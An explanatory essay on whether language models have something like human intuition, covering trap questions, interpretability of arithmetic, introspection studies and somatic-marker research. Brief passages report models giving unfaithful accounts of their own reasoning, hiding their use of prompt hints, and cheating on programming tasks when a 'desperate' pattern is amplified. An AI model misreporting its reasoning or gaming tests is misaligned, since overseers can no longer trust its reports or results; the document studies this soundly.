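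Another of their experiments suggests where the improvement came from. They gave GPT-3 solved problems of the same form to read before each question. Two examples raised its score on the widget problems from 2 to 92 percent. The doubling problems took seven examples to reach the same level, and the bat-and-ball problems took 30 to reach 78 percent. GPT-3 needed more examples when the shortcut was harder. A widget problem needs only a number copied from the question, a doubling problem needs the total minus one, and a bat-and-ball problem needs half the difference between the two prices in the question.

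ChatGPT had probably seen many such problems in training, so its high score may come from using a familiar method. Its quick answers are still just as intuitive in Simon's sense, but the test couldn't show whether the model had become more careful in general. The semantic illusions are a better test of this, since no single method solves them. With these too, telling GPT-3 to look for false assumptions raised its score, from 18 to 54 percent, so it had known many of the facts it failed to use.

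### The car wash

OpenAI replaced all these models long ago, and its later ones no longer get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. In early 2026, many of the best models then available failed a different kind of question. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away, and the model must say whether they should walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car has to be there. When the company Opper AI put a question of this kind to 53 models, most of them recommended walking.

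Some models gave long answers recommending walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives sample replies from Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. One of the two models calls the question trickier than it sounds, then recommends walking and lists three reasons.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) studied why models choose the wrong answer by comparing the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" before they could write any steps. Six of the seven favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. The paper then varied the distance, both for the car wash and for an ordinary trip to a coffee shop. In both versions, models switched from walking to driving as the distance grew. The need to bring the car to the car wash made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, but the answer the models favoured still depended on the distance. A model that had understood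 the situation would have favoured driving however near the car wash was.

People attribute this kind of error to System 1. A strong cue, the short distance, triggers a response that is right in nearly every similar situation, and a weaker consideration can't override it. When the paper hid or contradicted the distance, every model shifted towards recommending driving.

The models know that a car wash needs a car, and writing can help them use that knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions. With the bare question, the model never got it right. Adding facts about the user's car and where it stood raised the score to only 30 percent. The score rose to 85 percent when Jo made the model describe the situation and the task before recommending anything, because having to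 state the goal made the model take account of it. This is one model and one question, but the result fits the view that written steps serve a function similar to that of System 2.

### When written steps help less

Written steps seem to help less on broader tests. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions like the car wash one, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. In one, someone whose internet connection is down has to choose between googling the solution and phoning the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with long reasoning, got 80 percent right. GPT-5.4 got 71 percent and the much older GPT-4o got 40. Long reasoning added only about three points for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and it lowered scores on some kinds of question. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on questions about everyday physics, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word.

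Tang calls this overthinking, meaning that the model's first answer is right but it then reasons its way to a wrong one. With only five questions of each kind, though, a 20-point loss is one more wrong answer, so the pattern could be due to chance. Tang also calls the questions trivially easy for people but has no formal human scores to support this.

Yanjie He's *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) examined a more practical kind of trap, findings from economics and social science that contradict what most people would expect. For example, when a daycare centre fined parents for late pickup, they came later, because the fine turned an obligation into a service they could pay for. The study sorted 40 findings into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive ones. It asked four models about each finding in five ways, ten times each, for a total of 8,000 trials. Asking the models to think step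 by step multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 17 on obvious findings, but only by about five on counter-intuitive ones. When a model had to say whether something rose, fell or stayed the same, thinking step by step raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on the obvious findings and 14 on the others.

The paper suggests that the model's first impression influences its first written step, and that later steps only partly overcome it. This would fit Mercier and Sperber's description of the lone thinker. The daycare fines result also suggests this, because the models were right only 39 percent of the time about one of the most cited experiments in behavioural economics.

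But other figures in the same paper weaken the claim that quick thinking produces wrong answers. When the models had to name the direction of an effect, they were right on 69 percent of counter-intuitive findings and 68 percent of obvious ones, averaged over all the ways of asking. The three people who checked the sorting often disagreed about which findings were counter-intuitive. Their agreement score was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models also differed widely on the counter-intuitive findings, with GPT-4.1 getting 43 percent right and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 getting 95 percent.

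That last comparison is a reason not to treat any particular trap as a permanent limit. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are stronger than any OpenAI model in these tests, and a question that becomes famous for fooling models soon appears in their training data. The more lasting finding is that models and people fall for different traps. GPT-4 hardly ever fell for the bat-and-ball problem, which catches most people, while many of its successors fell for the car wash question.

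A much larger comparison also suggests that models' everyday judgements differ from people's. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 models, the newest from April 2026. The experiments test common sense, such as how far people expect a ball to roll or whom they blame for an accident. Many have no correct answer, so the score measures how closely a model's average answers follow people's, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. On experiments that use text, two halves of the same group of people match each other at 0.93. The best model reached 0.59 on these, and 0.43 on experiments with video. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but improved far more slowly here than in mathematics, science or programming. A low match isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that avoided a human bias would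 also score lower. But if models had fully learned people's quick common sense from reading, the match should be much closer.

### What "fast" and "effortless" mean for a network

When a person answers quickly, the speed is evidence of how they arrived at the answer, because they could have taken longer. A model's speed is not evidence of this kind, because each token takes one pass through the same layers, whether it is the "4" in the answer to two plus two or the first digit of a hard sum. The pass takes somewhat longer when there is more text to process, but not when the question is harder. How long the user waits depends mainly on the hardware and the length of the reply, so a long reply about the weather takes more time than a one-word solution to a riddle.

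It is just as hard to say what effort would mean for a language model. Psychologists test whether a task is effortless by seeing whether people can do it while remembering a string of digits, since effortful thinking uses the same limited working memory. A model's closest equivalent to working memory is the text in front of it, which Hagendorff and colleagues compare to a notepad. But that text can hold far more than five items, and the model can consult all of it at every step.

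Researchers can measure how much a model does before it writes anything down. They can then ask how hard a problem can be before the model needs written steps.

The most thorough study of this question, by Redwood Research, put GPT-5.5 at roughly three minutes of human work. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions about mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. For each question, they estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, paper and pencil. They took some of these times from existing records and some from small trials, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimate the rest. They then plotted each model's success rate against the human time and found the time at which it got half the questions right.

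That point has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. The 95 percent interval is wide, at 167 to 691 days, and its upper end rose to about five years when the researchers kept only questions on which they had timed people. Models allowed to write out their steps have improved about twice as fast on software tasks. Quick answers have been getting better, but most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from letting models write out their steps.

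The researchers also used a measure that doesn't depend on human times, the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, needed to solve each question. Without writing any steps, GPT-5.5 solves about half of the questions that took o3-mini 1,500 tokens. A newer model can therefore answer at once some questions that an older one had to work through in writing, much as Hinton expected in 1988 that a network with long experience would do more in a single settling.

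The three-minute figure is an average over very different questions and doesn't describe how the model spends its time. Still, nobody solves three-minute problems by System 1 alone, except perhaps experts in their own field. One problem in the LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, using four pairs of handcuffs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, which makes 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Claude Opus 4.5 got this right without writing any steps, though its prompt contained the problem five times.

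The repetition matters, and it shows that the amount of computation behind a quick answer isn't quite fixed. In the post's experiment, Opus 4.5 got 45 percent of about 900 fairly easy competition problems right when it was allowed to write only the answer. With meaningless text between the problem and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, the score rose to 51 percent. Rows of dots and mock Latin placeholder text worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem. None of this adds information, but every token, even a meaningless one, goes through all the layers, and later passes can use what the network computed there. Filler therefore allows more computation before the answer.

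Earlier research had found no such benefit in models released before 2024, and not every recent model gains from filler. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on long sums rose from 53 to 68 percent when the prompt repeated them, but fell to 32 percent with filler. The post doesn't establish what the models do with the extra passes, or whether they help with anything besides arithmetic. The extra passes also help much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 91 percent of the same competition problems when it could reason at length first.

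Models also fail, oddly, at some tasks that people find tedious but not hard. Opus 4.5 couldn't count the three-digit multiples of 11 that read the same backwards, although a patient child could list them (there are eight, from 121 to 979). Without written steps, it correctly solved fewer than half of the sums with five to seven operations. One user reports that even GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down while replacing each multiple of seven with another word, a version of a children's game.

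### Where the comparison with System 1 holds and where it breaks

Autonomy, one of Evans and Stanovich's two defining features of fast thinking, fits a forward pass well. The pass starts when the text arrives and runs through to the last layer, and the model can't stop it halfway in response to a sign of error. The car-wash errors also fit fast thinking, because a familiar cue outweighed a fact the models had learned. Quick answers also improve with exposure to similar cases, as GPT-3's did after a few solved examples.

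A model's quick answers don't match the popular picture of System 1, in which fast thinking handles easy, familiar things and calculation is left to System 2. Without written steps, a model can solve maths problems that take a person about three minutes and then lose count in a children's game. People therefore can't use their own sense of what is easy to predict which quick answers a model will get right. A chain of thought also resembles System 2 only loosely. Like human deliberation, it provides a place to keep intermediate results and a chance to state the goal, but each step comes from the same kind of pass as a quick answer. Mercier and Sperber would say something similar about people, since they see human reasoning as more intuition, applied to reasons. On the traditional theory, though, this is a real difference between models and people, because human System 2 is a distinct kind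 of process that can overrule System 1.

Models also don't show doubt by hesitating, as people often do. De Neys reports that people who give the tempting answer to a trap question usually take longer over it than over a similar question without a trap, and feel less sure of it. The delay gives a listener some warning. A model restricted to giving only its answer takes the same time over both questions, so if it has anything comparable to doubt, a user has to look for it in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or in its stated confidence.

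## Knowing the answer without knowing how

In a third sense of intuition, a person or system reaches an answer, often a reliable one, but cannot accurately explain how. The lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the living room was right but could not say why. Intuition in this sense need not be fast. Someone may take a week to choose between two flats and still be wrong about why they chose the one they did.

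The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what lies behind such judgements tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples is that people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but can rarely say how they recognise it. Another is that a cyclist who starts to tip to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it from a book would not be enough to teach a beginner to ride.

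Polanyi's cyclist has no explanation, but people often have one that is wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, whose title reverses Polanyi's remark. In one experiment, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the interviewers asked directly whether the position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

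A shopper who felt the pairs from left to right may have correctly reported that the last one felt softer. But the stockings were identical, so a difference in softness can't explain the choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People explain a choice by drawing on common ideas about why anyone would make it. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own judgements largely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation.

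The lieutenant admitted that he had no explanation, while the shoppers gave a false one. Language models, which learn from text full of explanations, usually behave like the shoppers.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a clear example because everyone agrees on the right answer and researchers have traced how a model reaches it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers two obvious guesses about how it does this. The model may have memorised a huge table of sums, or it may follow the method children learn at school.

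In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how a language model adds 36 and 59. They replaced part of the network with a more readable substitute made of "features", units that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features drove which others, and found two paths. Along one, the network worked out only the rough size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Along the other, it worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The paths then joined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

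The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced this longer conversation, they found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, who describe carrying the 1, but it learned to do sums through backpropagation, which adjusted its weights until the right digits came out and gave it no method to copy. The shoppers' reasons similarly came from common ideas about shopping, not from whatever had made them choose the last pair.

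The feature for adding a final 6 to a final 9 was also active in texts without a written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The model had to predict the volume's year, 1995, which is the journal's base year of 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence than the diagram of the two paths because it shows that changing the feature changes what the model writes.

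The method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The model's explanations are sometimes accurate. Anthropic reports that when the same model worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation, including a step for the square root of 64. But when the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, and they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that led there.

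### Numbers on circles

The last-digit path needs a way to track what a number ends in. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three mid-sized open models and found that each stores numbers as a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Height corresponds to the size of the number, and position around the turn corresponds to its remainder after division by a fixed number, called the period. The models use several periods at once, namely 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a number *a*, the network's internal values are roughly a fixed mixture of *a* itself and, for each period *T*, the pair cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), which gives a point on a circle.

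On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit lie at the same point, so adding a number means turning through its angle. The number 36 lies six tenths of the way round and 59 lies nine tenths. Together they make fifteen tenths, or one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. The full turn corresponds to the carried 1. In general, 2π*a*/*T* + 2π*b*/*T* = 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*, so the angles for two numbers add up to the angle for their sum.

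To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix for the right number into its internal values. This restored most of the model's preference for the correct answer, nearly as much as inserting all the values from the correct sum. They did most of this work on one model, GPT-J, which got 80 percent of two-digit sums right. The helix explained less for multiplying by 1.5 and for division, so the models probably use something else as well. Other researchers argue that models add with a collection of rules of thumb stored in individual neurons rather than a single procedure.

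A model can also use its method for adding numbers on questions that don't look like sums. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, which month comes six months after August (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*). They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It stores the months in a circle, so it could in principle have gone halfway round instead. The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

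The researchers checked this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying it from the question about August into a plain sum made the model answer 14, a number that appeared in neither question.

Llama gets 82 percent of the month questions right when the interval is a year or less, and most of its mistakes come when the answer runs past December. For questions it gets wrong, copying its internal state into a sum still produced the correct total 63 percent of the time. For the month twenty months after October, that total is 30. The model had often added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month, so the correct number never appeared in its answer. Llama also can't reliably give the remainder when asked directly to divide a number by 12, though turning 14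 into February requires this. Polanyi's cyclist similarly can't explicitly apply the rule for turning the handlebars, though he follows it when he rides.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* acknowledges a gap in this evidence. To control the answer by moving the numbers around their circles, the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal, so other parts of the network may also contribute to the answer.

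### Does the network know how to add?

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues that some language models have a kind of knowledge, using the definition of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies gave in 1990. Her argument counters a possible objection, that a network that produces right answers merely behaves as if it knew something.

On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written down inside it but some part of the system produces the behaviour the rule describes. Davies wanted this to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, a traditional computer program contains written rules and looks them up. At the other, a system only conforms to a rule, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule whatever goes on inside. Budding's example is a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs.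 Its answers may fit a rule about pointed ears and equally well a rule about slitted pupils, so we can't tell from the answers alone which rule, if either, guides it.

He set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences do. Second, cases that belong together must have a common cause inside the system. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same mechanism, rather than through two separately memorised answers. Third, these inputs must share some property that triggers that mechanism.

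Researchers can test the main condition, a common cause, by changing the suspected mechanism. If the sentences share that mechanism, the change should affect all of them and leave unrelated answers alone, whereas it would affect only one answer if the network had memorised each sentence separately. Budding relies on a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the place where GPT-J seemed to store a fact. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, the model also wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. It gave the new answer to most rephrased questions too, and most unrelated answers stayed the same.

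Such experiments help to answer an old objection by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar, and Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker was following when many possible sets fit what the speaker says. Changing the mechanism can rule out some sets that outside observation can't.

Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. In a network, "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no property that could send them to a common mechanism. Budding replies that words with similar meanings produce similar patterns in language models, and that close similarity can replace an identical property. This makes Davies's condition less strict, though the editing results suggest that similar inputs do go through a shared mechanism.

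Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored, so a successful edit doesn't show where the mechanism is. Some philosophers object to calling any of this knowledge, because knowing something normally involves believing it and having the concepts needed to state it. Budding leaves that question open and claims only that tacit knowledge is a useful way to explain what models do.

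The arithmetic findings support Budding's argument better than the Eiffel Tower example does. One feature handles both sums and journal citations, and replacing it changes the last digit in the expected way, which is the kind of common cause that Davies asked for. The findings fit Polanyi's meaning of "tacit" as well as Davies's. Davies calls knowledge tacit if the system does not contain it in written form, so that an observer has to work hard to find it, while Polanyi calls it tacit if the person who has it can't put it into words. A model can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so that knowledge is tacit only in Davies's sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding is tacit in both senses, because researchers had to work to find it in the network and the model described a different method.

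### Can models look inside themselves?

A model's wrong explanation of how it did one sum doesn't show that models can never report on their own workings. Introspection means learning about one's own states from the inside, so a good test of it must rule out that the model inferred the answer as an outsider would.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) built such a test around grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used pairs of sentences that differ by a small error, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability, which shows what it would tend to write, and asked the model which sentence was better English. If the model draws on its own knowledge of the language when it answers, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

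However, a model resembles itself more than it resembles a different model, so the researchers included near-twins, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points. A model that has access to its own internal states should predict its own probabilities better than it predicts its twin's.

Tests of 21 open models found no evidence of this advantage. The models were good at grammar by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with correlations no higher than 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers matched its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Song and colleagues got the same result when they asked models to choose the more likely next word, even in strings of random words, where no correct answer could make all the models agree. They concluded that a model's answers about language reflect real knowledge, but not the knowledge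 it uses to write.

The result casts doubt on an earlier finding by Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the others had trained on the same facts about them. Song and colleagues point out that this study didn't fully control for how similar the models were.

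Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a modest definition, under which a model introspects if it correctly describes one of its internal states and that state helped to cause the description. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote the poem. The explanation included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. They judged that the model was imitating writers who describe their work.

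They then asked about temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The user sets it for each conversation, so the model can't have learned its value in training. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and judged from the plainness of the sentence that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged that the setting was high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence, which led to the judgement. But any reader of the sentence could have made the same judgement, so it doesn't meet Song and colleagues' test. Such a modest definition leaves out what makes introspection interesting, though Nisbett and Wilson might say that much human self-knowledge works the same way.

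Newer experiments change a network's internal activity directly and test whether the model notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity as it worked, then asked the model about its state. Models sometimes reported that something was unusual and correctly named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the reports depended on the hidden change, which rules out the kind of inference Gemini made from its own sentence.

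In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to the text they are reading. A model may therefore be detecting that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is inside it.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Ferrara changed the internal activity of eight open models in some runs, left it untouched in others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, none of them did better than chance. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same internal activity could tell altered runs from untouched ones with 75 to 96 percent accuracy, depending on the model. After further training on this task, one model gave the right answer in all 200 test runs. The information was present in the models' internal activity,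 but they hadn't used it in their answers. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence when its activity had been altered.

These results don't necessarily contradict Lindsey's, because Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion weights and Lindsey's best results came from much larger commercial models. So far, the ability looks unreliable at best, and it may depend on size and training. The evidence on models' everyday explanations is more discouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which researchers hid hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. This closely resembles the stocking experiment, with the hint in place of the stocking's position on the table.

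### What a model could lack access to

Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its method for adding. It is clear what this would mean for a person. The shopper was conscious of the stockings, the interviewer and the feel of the fabric, but not of the effect of the stockings' position. A pocket calculator can't explain how it adds either, but nobody would say that its workings are hidden from it, because nothing in the calculator could have known about them.

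If "access" means conscious access, these experiments don't show whether a model is more like the shopper or the calculator, because none of them tests for consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan presume that Gemini's report about its temperature came without any conscious experience. If models have no conscious states, their arithmetic is unconscious only in the sense that the calculator's is.

But "access" can also mean that information inside a system reaches what the system reports. A model can lack access in this sense, as Ferrara's experiment shows. Information about the change was in the network up to the last layer before the answer, but the answer didn't reflect it. The calculator makes no reports that such information could reach. So it is literally true that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add without being able to say how.

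Still, the model that explains an answer may not be the one that gave it. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had written the earlier replies. A different model, shown a conversation in which the answer 95 already appears, would probably also explain that it had carried the 1. People can make a similar mistake. In experiments on choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other one. Most didn't notice, and many went on to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Lindsey found that some models can catch this kind of switch, telling their own earlier output from text the experimenter had inserted by recalling what they had intended to write.

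A model's design does not rule out an accurate report of how it reached an answer. Later passes through the network can use what earlier ones computed, as the experiments with filler text showed. But pretraining rewards explanations that resemble what people write, so it does little to teach a model to describe its own method. Ferrara's retrained model suggests that developers could change this, at least for narrow questions where they know the right answer. They can know it by setting the model's internal state themselves, which no experimenter can do with a thought in a person's brain.

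People can sometimes work out part of what they couldn't explain at first, as the nurses in the newborn unit did when researchers went through real cases with them. More questions about 36 + 59 might only have led Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe carrying the 1 in more detail. Lindsey and colleagues found the two paths it used to add the numbers by looking inside the network.

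## Intuition as a feeling: hunches, confidence and seemings

The nurse who walks past the bed and judges that the patient is getting worse can't explain why, but can report feeling worried. Many people would say the worry is the intuition. On their view, a system that recognises patterns, answers at once and can't explain itself still has no intuition unless it also feels something.

People mean different things when they say an answer feels right. A gambler may mean a reaction in the body, such as sweating before a risky bet. A student who writes down the first answer and moves on means confidence, the sense that the answer needs no checking. A philosopher usually means that a claim strikes her as true before she has any argument for it. The evidence about models differs in each case.

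### Gut feelings and a card game

The best-known theory of gut feelings comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact but their emotional reactions were not, and they made poor decisions in everyday life. Damasio proposed that they lacked somatic (bodily) markers. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain links the reaction with that kind of choice. When the person next considers something similar, part of the reaction returns and works as an "alarm bell". If the earlier outcome was good, the returning reaction draws the person toward the choice. Damasio didn't think these reactions replace reasoning, and he rejected any account of decisions based on conditioning alone or cognition alone.

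To study this, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B pay $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D pay $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Penalties are frequent and smaller in A and C, and rare and larger in B and D. Players don't know the payoffs or penalties in advance, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

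The game's most famous result appeared in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Bechara's team measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which rises with slight sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. After the first 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, they asked the players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks, and to prefer the good ones, while they still said they knew nothing. They could typically voice a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and explain the game by about card 80. Patients with the brain damage never developed the advance sweating and kept choosing the bad decks, even when they had worked out which ones were bad.

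If this is right, a bodily feeling can guide a person to the better choice before the person knows why it is better. The lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the living room would be an example.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said, because people often leave tentative ideas out of their answers to open questions. They asked 20 students the original questions during the game and gave 20 others a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, named the deck they would keep if they could have only one, and estimated what each deck would win or lose on average. They also estimated each deck's usual win, the number of penalties in ten cards and the average penalty, from which the researchers could calculate an expected result. For deck B, accurate answers give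 100 − (1/10 × 1,250) = −25, a loss of $25 a card.

With the original questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997. With the detailed questions, they found that most players already knew which decks had done best for them each time they were asked. More players knew this than acted on it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the two who couldn't, one was picking cards at random and the other could explain her preference in words. Maia and McClelland stress that this doesn't prove the players acted on what they knew, only that their choices can be explained without an unconscious feeling.

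They also reinterpreted the rest of the evidence. The bad decks in the original game have the most variable results, so players may sweat because the outcome is uncertain, not because the deck is bad. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks and still preferred them. Deck B pays $100 a card for a long run before its first penalty of $1,250, so the patients may have been slow to give up a habit that had worked. When researchers reshuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients did about as well as healthy players.

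Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory is about an emotional signal, which can be present or absent whatever the player knows. On their view, the theory predicts that patients can know the right choice and still fail to make it. They added that giving up a habit requires a "stop" signal, which they consider a somatic marker. This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because slowness in giving up a habit now also counts as evidence for it.

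Later work has given the theory little support. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow (2023) had people choose between two "money machines", one of which became worse partway through without warning. Skin responses before a choice did not reliably predict good choices in either of their two studies, each with 36 people. They also cite a review of almost 4,000 articles that mention the Iowa game, which found only 20 studies that used these advance responses to test the theory in healthy people.

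### Models at the card table

Some models play the game well. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, gave it to 1,763 Chinese undergraduates and three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and two from the GLM family. Each model played as 48 separate participants, with and without a written chain of thought. Because the models had probably read about the game in training, the researchers replaced the deck letters with random three-letter strings. They discarded some of the GLM models' games because the models repeated the same choices regardless of the results. In the remaining games, DeepSeek-V3 and one GLM model won significantly more than the students overall and about as much as the 48 best students.

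The researchers then fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices. The language models chose more consistently than people, but people made better use of outcomes from earlier in the game. The researchers suggest that this advantage may come from emotional systems such as somatic markers, which they say language models lack. But their evidence for this consists of card choices. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, applied a different mathematical model to similar evidence and concluded that language models actually rely more on accumulated outcomes than people do. All five language models in their study outscored 120 people.

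Li and colleagues also compared the players with two simple computer strategies that track what each deck has paid and occasionally try another. Nobody thinks such programs have hunches, yet they play almost perfectly, and four of the five models came close to matching them. A language model is also given the results of past draws as text, so it can treat the game as bookkeeping. The patients' bad play doesn't show that every player needs gut feelings, so a model that plays well may not have them.

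A better test is to look inside the model for something that plays the part of a marker. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity typical of each emotion. Then they wrote messages in which a user says they have taken Tylenol and asks for advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

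These patterns also affect choices. The researchers offered the model pairs of tasks from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose the task that activated patterns for pleasant emotions. Strengthening such a pattern while the model read about a task made it more likely to choose that task. In other tests, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often on programming problems it couldn't solve, in some cases without any emotion appearing in the text it wrote. Damasio likewise thought that markers could work without the person noticing them.

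This is the closest known counterpart to a somatic marker in a commercial model. A person's markers come from that person's own good and bad outcomes, whereas the model acquired its patterns mostly in pretraining, by learning to predict how frightened or happy people write. The patterns also mainly follow the current passage. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking Claude's own role. Anthropic adds that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

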